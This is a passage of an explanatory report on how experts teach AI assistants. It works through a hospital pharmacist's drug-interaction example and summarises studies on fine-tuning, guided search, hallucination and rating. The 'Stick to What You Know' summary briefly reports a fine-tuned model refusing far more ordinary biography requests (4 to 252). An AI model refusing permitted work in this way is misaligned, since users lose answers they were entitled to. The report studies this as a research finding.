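# How experts teach AI assistants by supplying answers, guiding search and rating outputs

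## How an expert can teach a language model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT uses a language model, a program that predicts text, to answer questions in ordinary language. The model takes in some text, computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers give a model its general abilities by training it on very large collections of text. Experts, meaning people with professional or specialist knowledge of a task, can then teach it more by writing answers for it to imitate, guiding how it finds and selects information, or rating what it produces.

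### Weights and context

Apart from some randomness in the choice of words, a model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. The context is the text the model receives when it answers: the user's question, the developer's instructions, and any documents or stored notes that come with them.

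An expert's lesson can go into a model's weights or into its context. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further, often on a few hundred or a few thousand questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning changes the weights using scores. A person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context. The model then uses those passages to write its answer, and its weights stay the same.

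Anyone can read, edit or delete a lesson in the context, but it takes up some of the limited space there and works only while it is present. A lesson in the weights is always present and takes up none of that space, but nobody can read it directly, and removing it requires more training or a return to an earlier version of the model.

The same information can also have different effects in the context and in the weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description, and the researchers tested whether the model could pick the right name from the description. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning, but nearly perfect when the whole set of sentences was in the context.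 When the researchers used a language model to add rephrasings, reversals and inferences to the fine-tuning set, accuracy rose to a similar level. The gap was smaller in a richer set of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, where fine-tuning alone managed some reversals. No experts took part, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, so the size of the gap may not carry over. But experts who teach by fine-tuning probably still face the risk that a model trained on a fact in one wording won't recall it when a user asks the question in reverse.

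Context also has weaknesses. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf flagship models struggle to use written corrections during complex reasoning tasks, and it uses reinforcement learning to train that skill. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives a limit on what fine-tuning can add when the material fits into the context. On average, fine-tuning can improve the model's predictions by no more than the gap between its predictions with the material in context and the best predictions the material allows. A model that already makes good use of a document in context therefore has little to gain from training on it.

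### Three ways of teaching

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A hospital runs an assistant that answers doctors' questions about drug interactions, and a clinical pharmacist teaches it. A doctor asks whether a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, may start a course of the antibiotic clarithromycin. The assistant's draft wrongly calls the combination acceptable as long as the patient watches for muscle pain. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and the patient risks severe muscle damage. The doctor should stop the simvastatin during the course or choose another antibiotic.

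The pharmacist can write the right answer herself, with the reason and the advice, for the model to imitate. This is called a demonstration, and in other tasks it may be a full sequence of steps rather than a single answer.

She can also look at how the assistant arrived at its draft. Suppose it searched for "clarithromycin side effects" and found a general patient leaflet. She replaces the query with one that names both drugs, marks the relevant passage in the hospital's interaction reference, and lets the assistant rewrite the answer. In this method, called guided search, the teacher corrects or chooses the queries, sources, passages or next research steps, and the model writes the answer.

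She can instead rate the draft as it stands, by calling it unsafe, giving it two points out of ten, preferring another draft to it, or marking it against a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, such as "names the interaction" and "tells the doctor what to do about the simvastatin". Any comment she adds on what is right or wrong is a critique. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict such ratings, so that they can score many more drafts than she could read.

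In practice, the three ways of teaching overlap. A pharmacist who rewrites half of a draft has both judged it and shown the assistant a better answer. The same teaching can also be used in different ways. Her written answer can go into a training set or into the assistant's instructions as an example answer. Her corrected search query can help with a single question, and a few hundred such corrections can be used to fine-tune how the model searches.

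### Effort, legibility and intrusiveness

Three measures help to compare these ways of teaching. Effort is the expert time, money and interruption of work that a lesson requires. Legibility is how well a person can read what the teaching contains, before or after training. Intrusiveness is how far the teaching replaces the model's own output or steps, and also how much behaviour it changes beyond the lesson. These two parts of intrusiveness can differ in degree, as they do with ratings.

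Before seeing any evidence, one would expect demonstrations to take the most effort per lesson, because the pharmacist has to write, check and stand behind every sentence. They should be easy to read before training, since a colleague can look at the answer. This advantage may largely disappear after fine-tuning, when the colleague can still read the text but can't tell from it what the model has generalised. One would also expect demonstrations to be intrusive, because they replace the whole answer, including its length, tone and layout, and the model may pick up the pharmacist's writing habits along with her pharmacology.

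Guided search should require less writing from the expert but may interrupt her more, because she has to follow the assistant's steps and step in at the right moment. It should be highly legible, since the query and the marked passage remain visible and a doctor who doubts the answer can check the source. The expert intrudes on the assistant's work by overriding some of its steps, but she doesn't change its wording. Her correction should have little effect on unrelated questions as long as it stays in the context.

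Rating a draft takes one click, but the pharmacist first has to read the draft closely enough to catch any errors. Each rating also carries little information. A choice between two drafts conveys at most one bit, and a score on a ten-point scale at most about 3.3 bits, so training probably needs a great many ratings. Scores are probably hard to interpret too, since two out of ten could mean that the answer is dangerous or that it is badly organised. A rubric or a critique should help. Rating intrudes least in the sense that it leaves the model's own output in place, but once ratings drive reinforcement learning, they may well change the model's behaviour on questions the pharmacist never saw.

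These expectations all come from the form of the lessons. They need to be tested with experiments, and some may be wrong.

### Machine teaching before language models

Before current AI assistants existed, Simard, Amershi and colleagues argued in *Machine Teaching* (2017) for a separate discipline focused on the teacher. They defined machine learning research as aiming to make the learner better by improving algorithms, and machine teaching research as aiming to make the teacher more productive. They wanted to measure success relative to the human effort required. The teachers would be domain experts, who would not need the skills of a machine-learning specialist. The goal was to have as many of these teachers as there are software engineers, which would mean tens of millions.

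By their account of ordinary practice at the time, the owner of a problem wrote guidelines, sent perhaps 50,000 examples to outside workers for labelling, often discovered that the guidelines were wrong, and started again. Specialists then chose an algorithm and engineers adjusted its inputs. One round typically took weeks. The teacher's idea of the task could also change along the way. In one of their examples, a teacher labels the web pages of botanical gardens as "gardening", later decides that they do not belong there, and has to relabel every one. Simard and colleagues proposed that the teacher split "gardening" into smaller concepts from the start, so that she could move botanical gardens in or out with a single change. The pharmacist may face the same difficulty if she decides, after 300 ratings, that an answer without a recommended alternative is no longer good enough.

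Burges, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, came close to the second and third measures. They wanted systems to be interpretable, so that the designer can easily understand why a system makes the assertions it does, and correctable, so that a person can fix its errors and improve its performance on new cases while introducing few or no new errors. They considered adding labelled examples and retraining a clumsy way to fix mistakes, because it can make previously correct predictions wrong. They instead proposed a system of editable language rules that a teacher without technical training could tune. On a thousand utterances from users of Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, it detected the intention to buy something about as well as a machine-learning service of the time, and the complete model fitted on one readable page. Few systems since have been as easy to read, but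 the task was narrow.

Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, argued that communities of experts could build systems directly, much as volunteers build open source software, by teaching them concepts and definitions. Ramos, Meek and colleagues, in *Interactive machine teaching*, built a teaching environment and observed how people without machine-learning knowledge used it. Much of this work concerned classifiers, which assign labels, and teachers had to supply the features that distinguish one label from another. A language model has already learned many such features in training, and experts can instruct it in plain sentences. This removes much of the technical barrier, but the model no longer fits on one page.

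### A classification of feedback from education research

A teacher who can write to the learner in sentences has to decide what to say, and education researchers have studied this problem for decades. *A Review of Feedback Models and Theories* (Lipnevich and Panadero, 2021) describes 14 influential accounts. One of these, by Kulhavy and Stock, separates verification, which tells the learner whether a response is right or wrong, from elaboration, which covers everything else a teacher might add. Another, by Ramaprasad, defines feedback as information about the gap between an actual level and a reference level that someone uses to alter that gap. By this definition, the pharmacist's ratings are not feedback until someone uses them to change the model.

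Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, adapted this literature to language models. They sort the content of feedback into four types:

- Learner status: what the model got right or wrong ("the draft misses the interaction").
- Goal: the target performance, as a correct answer or an example solution.
- Procedural: instructions for the next attempt ("search for both drug names together").
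- Peripheral: supporting information, such as an explanation of how the body breaks down simvastatin.

Ten further dimensions describe how the teacher gives feedback. They include its granularity (whether a remark addresses the whole answer or one word), how much of the answer the feedback covers, which criteria the teacher applies, and whether the information is new to the model.

The scheme is useful because it shows what each way of teaching leaves out. A score alone conveys only learner status. A demonstration shows the goal but doesn't identify the error in the draft. Correcting a search query comes closest to procedural feedback.

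It is unclear whether the types differ in their effect on a language model. Borges and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is purely theoretical and that nobody has confirmed that all ten dimensions matter. Evidence from human learners is not a reliable guide either. Lipnevich and Panadero consider it beyond dispute that feedback helps students, but an older analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, which Borges and colleagues cite, found that feedback harmed performance in 38% of cases. The framework for language models also leaves out some of the explanations for human reactions, such as motivation and emotion.

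### Expert, crowdworker or stronger model

Researchers sometimes use "expert" to mean a language model rather than a person. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the expert is Gemma 4 31B, which corrected and criticised the mistakes of four student models in simulated customer service and online shopping. It also had access to the reference actions and evaluation criteria for each task. When the expert worked without this access, but with otherwise unchanged instructions, the success rates of the three smaller students fell by about 7.5 percentage points on average. The fourth student was another copy of Gemma 4 31B. The experiment gives evidence about how models respond to critiques, but a hospital could not use it to predict how well its pharmacist would teach or how much of her week teaching would take.

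It is therefore important to ask who or what did the teaching in any study. Besides experts, the common teachers are crowdworkers and stronger models. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online, usually without professional knowledge of the subject. Stronger models teach weaker ones through distillation, in which the weaker model trains on the stronger one's outputs. Teams often use substitutes for experts for practical reasons. The development team observed in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) regarded expert input as ideal but still relied on developers and on automated judging by a language model. Some of the experts who did take part had trouble understanding what they were supposed to evaluate.

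Crowdworkers can miss what an expert sees. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people in distress and asked, among other things, whether a reply endorsed the user's account of who or what was to blame. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified. Two language models used as judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. In a study for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how assistants support human agency, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while a language model's agreement with the workers' average was 0.583. The researchers suspected that the workers had limited domain knowledge or too little time per task. But an average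 is steadier than one person's ratings, and agreement with crowdworkers does not show that either the model or the workers were right.

A stronger model may thus be a better stand-in for an expert than a crowd, at least for some kinds of marking. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts who marked the same answers against expert rubrics agreed at 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535. The models only had to decide whether an answer met existing criteria, so the result supports delegating the marking but does not show who could write the rubric.

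## Supplying answers for the model to imitate

Fine-tuning a model on an expert's demonstrations makes it more likely to write similar answers. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. Most demonstrations are written answers, but people can also demonstrate actions. For example, people browsed the web to give OpenAI's WebGPT demonstrations to copy.

### From questions to a tested model

The pharmacist starts by choosing questions. Questions that doctors have already asked the assistant are usually better than ones she makes up, because they leave out details and include odd combinations, as happens on the wards. She also needs a variety of questions. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one copy of a small model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on many subjects, and another copy on 2,000 how-to articles from wikiHow. ChatGPT graded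 the first copy as clearly more helpful, although the two sources differ in more than variety.

She should set the test questions aside before anyone writes an answer. Zhou and colleagues took most of their test questions from a separate group of writers, but the two groups had talked enough to share some assumptions. In a hospital, taking test questions from a later month or another department would separate them more cleanly from the training questions.

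Next she writes the answers and decides whether to include the working or only the conclusion. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained on conclusions alone learns to predict the answer without writing out any reasoning, while one trained on full solutions learns to produce the steps first. A model that already reasons in writing may stop doing so if its new training answers contain no reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines this loss in four small reasoning models fine-tuned on science questions.

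An expert can write answers from scratch or edit the model's drafts. Editing is probably quicker, but a tired expert can miss an error in a plausible draft. Edits can also be extensive. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) offered 16 participants GPT-4's email drafts as a starting point, and the participants often changed nearly half of the text. Either way, a consistent format seems to help. In preliminary experiments by Zhou and colleagues, models did better when the answers followed one pattern, often a short acknowledgement of the question and then the answer.

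A second expert should review each answer, ideally after writing down her own conclusion so that the first answer doesn't sway her. Disagreement is likely, since the experts who marked answers for PRBench agreed only moderately even with a rubric. If the two pharmacists cannot settle a case, they should leave it out or write an answer that states the uncertainty. Review matters more when the set is small, because one wrong answer in a set of twenty is 5% of the training data.

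An engineer fine-tuning the model has to choose when to stop. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs, or passes through the whole training set, but kept a version from between the fifth and the tenth. They selected it by hand using 50 held-out questions, because perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text, did not track the quality of the model's answers.

The last step is to test the trained model on the questions held back at the start. The pharmacist should compare its answers with those of the original model, both with and without a few of her demonstrations in the original model's context. If the trained model does no better than the original model with demonstrations, she can use the original and keep the demonstrations in its context.

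### What the training loss measures

During fine-tuning, a formula called the loss measures how far the model is from reproducing the expert's answer. The software adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, where a token is a word or a piece of one, the loss is

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

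Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the expert's next token, given the question and the expert's answer so far. The logarithm is natural. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) state the same loss as an average over all the questions and answers in the training set.

Suppose the pharmacist's answer begins "Stop simvastatin", and each word is one token. The model gives "Stop" a probability of only 0.2, because it would more likely begin with "Yes". The loss on that token is −log 0.2, or 1.61. After "Stop", the model gives "simvastatin" a probability of 0.8, which adds a loss of 0.22, for a total of 1.83. If training raises the probability of "Stop" to 0.8 as well, the total falls to about 0.45. A token to which the model already gives a probability near 1 adds almost no loss, so training on it barely changes the model.

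The formula has no term for a word's importance. If the pharmacist had opened with "Thanks for checking" and the model had given "Thanks" a probability of 0.2, that word would also have added 1.61 to the loss, as much as the word that protects the patient. The loss also doesn't mark which sentences give the reasons for her advice. If she writes that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, the model will become more likely to write such a sentence, but the loss treats it as more tokens to predict. The model has to learn the connection between the reason and the advice from patterns across many examples, and it may not learn it at all.

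A third limitation is that training treats only the expert's exact wording as right. "Discontinue simvastatin" would serve the doctor equally well, but training lowers the probability of "Discontinue" as it raises that of "Stop". Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. One copy of the model has the expert's answer in its context and computes probabilities for every possible next token. A second copy sees only the question and is trained to match those probabilities, so "Discontinue" can keep some of its probability. In tests with Qwen and Llama models, the method gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on several new tasks, and it usually lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks by less.

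### How few demonstrations can be enough

LIMA was an early and influential case for small training sets. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On 300 test questions, crowdworkers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons. The figure was 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had learned from human ratings as well as example answers. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating half of them excellent and finding six that failed to do what the question asked.

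From this they argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a pharmacist needs only a few examples to teach the assistant how to present a drug interaction, but can't expect them to teach it much pharmacology.

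A thousand answers is still a lot for one expert. Shaikh and colleagues developed a method called DITTO that works with fewer than ten. It relies on the assumption that whatever the expert wrote is better than anything the model would write for the same task, and uses this to turn a handful of demonstrations into many comparisons:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. For each demonstrated task, have the current model write several answers of its own.
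3. Pair these answers so that the expert's text always wins against the model's. Most pairs (70%) set the demonstration against the current model's output, and 20% set it against the output of earlier versions. In the remaining 10%, a later version's output wins against an earlier one's.
4. Train on the pairs with a method that makes the winning text more likely and the losing text less likely, then return to the second step with the updated model.

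Seven demonstrations and ten model answers to each task give 70 comparisons between the expert's text and the model's in each round. Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the expert's text, while DITTO also lowers the probability of the model's usual phrases. DITTO's average win rate against other methods fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers generated all the model's answers at the start instead of in repeated rounds.

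Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded most like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, and ordinary fine-tuning about 65%. In the study with 16 participants, each person supplied four emails and then chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of the time, fine-tuning 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the same emails in its context 51.6%. GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined won 46.9%, even though many participants were doctoral students used to prompting. Most of the benefit came from the first three demonstrations, and each further one added less.

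The researchers also asked how many ratings it would take to match four demonstrations. One of them wrote the four emails and then chose the better of two model outputs 500 times. When the outputs came from the original model, training on all 500 choices did not bring it any closer to DITTO's result. When they came from a model already fine-tuned on the four emails, the choices helped, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500. The original model probably never wrote anything close to what the researcher wanted, so choosing between its outputs could not teach it to write that way.

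This is a striking difference in favour of demonstrations, but it comes from one person, one kind of writing and a 7-billion-parameter model. Style is also likely to be where demonstrations work best, because a person can show a voice more easily than describe it. DITTO relies on the expert's answer being better than the model's drafts, which may not be true in pharmacology. If the pharmacist's answer contains a mistake and one of the model's drafts is correct, DITTO trains the model to prefer the mistaken answer.

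### Reasoning written by experts and by models

Reasoning can be taught with just as few demonstrations. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that 20 worked solutions were enough to turn Qwen2.5-32B, a model without special reasoning training, into one that reasons at length. But those solutions came from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The researchers also collected solutions from people and improved them through several rounds of editing, but training on these was still less effective than training on QwQ's.

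*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists several other well-known small datasets, including s1K and OpenThoughts, whose reasoning also came from large reasoning models. Success with a thousand such examples is therefore weak evidence that a thousand expert-written solutions would do as well.

Chandra and colleagues compared human and model teachers by fine-tuning small models on competition mathematics solutions written either by people or by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. Gemma-2-2B scored at best 17% on new problems after training on the human solutions and 23% after training on the model's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 19% and 23%. Even training on model-written solutions that ended in a wrong answer could lead to higher scores than training on correct human solutions to the same problems.

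They attribute this to model-written text being closer to what the student model would write, and so easier to learn from. Two observations support this. Human solutions had a higher loss at the start of training, meaning the student predicted them less well, and accuracy improved when a language model paraphrased them before training. Correctness still mattered. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

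This result doesn't show that experts should leave reasoning to models. The student models were small, and in mathematics a program can check the final answer and strong models already solve the problems. A hospital pharmacist is useful for questions where neither is true. But the result does suggest that she could write out her reasoning briefly in her own way, have the model expand and rephrase it, and then check that her meaning hasn't changed. Editing the model's draft may have a similar advantage, because much of the wording stays the model's own.

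The demonstrations of reasoning that are easiest to check may not be the ones that teach a model best. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a program built short, correct reasoning steps from the relevant facts in a passage. Models trained on these steps did worse than models trained on either DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning or summaries of it.

### Recordings of professional work

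An expert may find it easier to do a task than to write down how she does it. Several recent systems record experts working at a computer and have a model turn the recordings into instructions. Most of these systems put the instructions in the context of an AI agent, a program that operates software on its own, so people can still read them.

The recorder in *Work2Skill* (2026) saves screen video, still images, mouse and keyboard activity, and whatever information the interface provides. A second program reviews this evidence, returns to unclear steps and writes a reusable description of the procedure. *UI-Mate* (2026) lets a user demonstrate a task once, correct a model's step-by-step description of it, and attach that description to later tasks of the same kind. It stores the user's corrections separately from the model's text so that neither overwrites the other.

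The clearest case with professionals is *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026), which recorded experts using PVsyst, a program for designing solar power systems. The system combined their recorded steps with written guidance and the settings for each job. Agents using either open or proprietary models completed more tasks with these instructions. The case study covered only one program, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

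People seem to like teaching by demonstration. Participants in *ALLOY* (2025), a study of a system that builds workflows from demonstrations, felt that showing a task captured their know-how more naturally than writing prompts. Several started without a complete plan and worked it out as they went. This is convenient for the teacher, but the recording may then contain detours that the model should not copy.

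Recordings also need cleaning, and they leave things out. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, logged their actions and screens, and had to merge runs of keystrokes and scrolling into meaningful steps. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on old business software, warns that screen recordings can miss keyboard shortcuts, typing off screen and unstated assumptions about the field. If the pharmacist glances at a printed chart before she clicks "approve", the recording will show only the click. *LegacyWorld* used recordings to capture the order of steps and determined the correct end result by other means.

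### Style without substance

A model can copy how an expert writes without learning what she knows. *Gradual Learning* (2024) summarises earlier research which found that fine-tuning mainly taught models the style of the training answers and little of their factual content. One partial explanation is that an expert's greeting, layout and favourite phrases recur in every answer, so the model gets many chances to learn them, while a fact about one pair of drugs may occur only once.

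The failure is easy to overlook because the answers look better. They have the right length and professional caution, and readers without specialist knowledge may well prefer them. The evidence for small sets of answers cannot show whether a model has learned a professional's subject, because crowdworkers judged LIMA by which answer they preferred and GPT-4 judged DITTO by how closely its writing resembled a particular writer's.

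The pharmacist can look for the problem by marking content and presentation separately on the test questions. She can also change one fact so that the right answer changes but the question otherwise looks the same. For example, the doctor's question could be about amoxicillin, an antibiotic that does not slow the breakdown of simvastatin. A model that has learned only the form of her answers may still tell the doctor to stop the simvastatin, in her tone and with her usual explanation.

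### Facts the model did not know

More seriously, when demonstrations contain facts that are new to the model, it may begin to answer other questions wrongly, including some it used to answer correctly. Researchers call such invented answers hallucinations.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions whose answers came from Wikidata, a public database. They asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They grouped the known facts by how reliably the model produced them, then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

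The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done little harm. With longer training it learned more of them, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number learned. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, accuracy on facts that the model had once produced reliably was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

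Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. A third remedy was to keep the questions about those facts but replace their answers with "I don't know". When half the training set was unknown facts, the model trained on the original answers attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. With the replaced answers, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers it gave.

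The same experiment also qualifies the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training the model on facts it produced only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for the facts it knew most reliably. If fine-tuning taught only style, the choice between two sets of short answers in the same format should hardly have mattered.

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and answers of a few words. Later studies have extended the finding and looked for its cause:

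- Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, worked mostly with invented biographies and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The harm was greatest when every fact of one type was new, for example every person's university. Even a small number of such facts did more damage if no familiar ones of the same type accompanied them. The trained model paid less attention to the name in the question, and a little familiar material near the end of training largely corrected this.
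- Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones, and stayed stable when the training set held only known facts. A penalty for drifting away from the probabilities of an earlier copy of the model cut the fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

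Kaplan and colleagues also found that new facts interfere with old ones that resemble them. The model forgot more as it learned more facts about invented names that looked real, but even a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting. Drug names share endings such as "-statin" and "-mycin", so teaching a model about new drugs might cause a lot of forgetting.

Longer answers raise a further difficulty because one answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke 3,468 crowd-written answers into separate claims and questioned the model about each one before fine-tuning. A stronger model then rewrote the answers without the claims that the first model could not recall consistently, which removed about a fifth of the factual claims. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model for short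 biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims when it was trained on the original answers and 56.2% when it was trained on the rewritten ones. But training on the rewritten answers also increased the number of biographies it refused to write from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

The drawback of this remedy for a hospital is that the claims the model can't recall are often the ones the pharmacist wants to teach. She can avoid the conflict by putting new facts, such as this year's changes to the hospital's drug list, into the documents that the assistant searches, and using demonstrations to show how to apply them. Becker and colleagues likewise consider fine-tuning on demonstrations a poor way to add knowledge, and recommend retrieval or longer training on plain text. To check whether fine-tuning has already harmed the model, she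 can retest it on questions that it answered correctly beforehand.

### Checks that the answer leaves out

An expert's answer often depends on checks that it doesn't mention. Suppose the pharmacist recommends azithromycin in place of clarithromycin. Azithromycin can disturb the heart rhythm of susceptible patients, so she first checks the patient's record and finds no such risk, but she writes only "Use azithromycin instead". If the other demonstrations also involve patients without this risk, the training set doesn't show whether the recommendation depends on the check or always applies.

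The model's answers will then look right on ordinary cases but be wrong on the exceptions. A test set of routine questions could miss these errors. The pharmacist can test for them with pairs of questions that differ only in the fact she would have checked, here whether the patient has a history of rhythm problems.

Demonstrations that include written reasoning can show a model how to check whether a conclusion applies. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trained two models to answer from conflicting pieces of evidence, or to refuse when they should. With only minimal instructions in the prompt, the share of refusals that were justified was about 19 percentage points higher when the training answers included reasoning than when they did not. This is indirect evidence for clinical work, but it fits the idea that a conclusion alone does not show when it applies.

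The reasoning helps only if the expert includes what she did, and experienced people may no longer notice some of their checks. The second expert can look for missing checks by asking, for each answer, what fact about the patient would have changed the advice. If the answer doesn't mention that fact, the first pharmacist should add it and write a companion question in which changing the fact changes the advice.

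## Guiding the model to find and select information

A written answer may not show the checks behind it, such as the pharmacist reviewing a patient's heart history before she recommends azithromycin. In guided search, she teaches these steps directly. To look something up, an assistant has to write a query, choose sources, pick out a passage, decide whether to search further and build an answer from the results. An expert can step in at any of these points.

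### Five places to correct a search

In the simvastatin example, the pharmacist changes the assistant's query to "simvastatin clarithromycin interaction". The new search returns a patient leaflet, a discussion forum and the hospital's interaction reference. The assistant opens the leaflet because it is listed first, so the pharmacist picks the reference instead.

The reference covers several statins on one page. The assistant copies a paragraph about a different statin, which some patients can continue at a lower dose, so the expert marks the paragraph about simvastatin. The assistant then has what it needs to warn the doctor and starts writing. She stops it because the doctor still needs an antibiotic, and tells it to look up the hospital's alternatives for this infection and check each one against the patient's other medicines. Once the assistant has all the right passages, it still writes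 that the patient should watch for muscle pain, so she rewrites the answer.

An engineer can save each correction as a training example, with what the assistant had in front of it as the input and the pharmacist's correction as the target:

| Point | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The doctor's question and the conversation so far | "simvastatin clarithromycin interaction" |
| Source | The question and the list of search results | The hospital's interaction reference |
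| Passage | The question and the page from the reference | The paragraph about simvastatin |
| Next step | The question and everything found so far | "Look up the alternatives and check each one" |
| Answer | The question and the chosen passages | The pharmacist's corrected answer |

Some corrections yield more than one example. When she chose the reference, she also ranked it above the leaflet and the forum. An engineer can use both comparisons to train the software that orders the search results. The paragraph about the other statin is worth keeping as an example of a plausible but wrong choice.

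The corrected answer is a demonstration, but its input includes the evidence, so the model can take the facts from the passages instead of recalling them.

The expert should correct the earliest mistake first. If the query is wrong, the right page may never appear, and correcting the answer would only teach the model to write the best answer it can from poor sources. The software also has to save the search results and pages as they were when she made the correction, because search results change and a corrected query or passage is of little use for training without its original input.

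### Browsing demonstrations and quoted evidence

Early researchers taught models to search by having people carry out whole searches. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser for OpenAI's GPT-3. The model could give commands to search Bing, follow a link, find text on a page, scroll, save a quotation as a reference, and stop browsing to write its answer. GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so contractors used the same browser to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. From about 6,000 of these demonstrations, the model learned to predict which command a person would give next. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict their choices.

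The demonstrations taught the model to browse, and the comparisons improved its answers. In the best version, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. People preferred this answer 68% of the time over one from the model trained only on demonstrations, 56% of the time over the demonstrators' own answers, and 69% of the time over the forum's highest-voted answers. More demonstrations would probably have added little. Doubling their number raised the reward model's score by about 0.13, which on the researchers' scale means people would prefer the new answer only about 53% of the time.

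The comparisons covered only the finished answer and its references, so they didn't show whether a bad query had caused a bad answer.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system whose model was trained to choose passages that support its answers. The system sent the user's question to Google unchanged. The model then read the resulting pages and wrote an answer with a supporting quotation, which the software forced to match the page word for word. Paid contractors judged whether the answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. The researchers used training data only from contractors who had agreed with the researchers' preferences on about 85% of a test set. Contractors picked good examples from answers the model had already produced,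 so nobody had to write demonstrations.

On 115 factual questions, raters found the fine-tuned model's first answer both plausible and supported 50.4% of the time. The figure rose to 80.0% when a reward model trained on the contractors' judgements chose the best of 64 answers. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the same change raised the figure from 36.4% to 57.9%, and a version with reinforcement learning reached 66.9%. The system could also use the reward model to determine when to answer "I don't know". When it declined about 30% of the questions, more than 90% of its remaining factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations met both criteria.

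Both systems made answers easier to check. The pharmacist can quickly compare an answer with a quoted sentence, but if a claim has no source, she has to look it up in the reference.

### The FITS experiment

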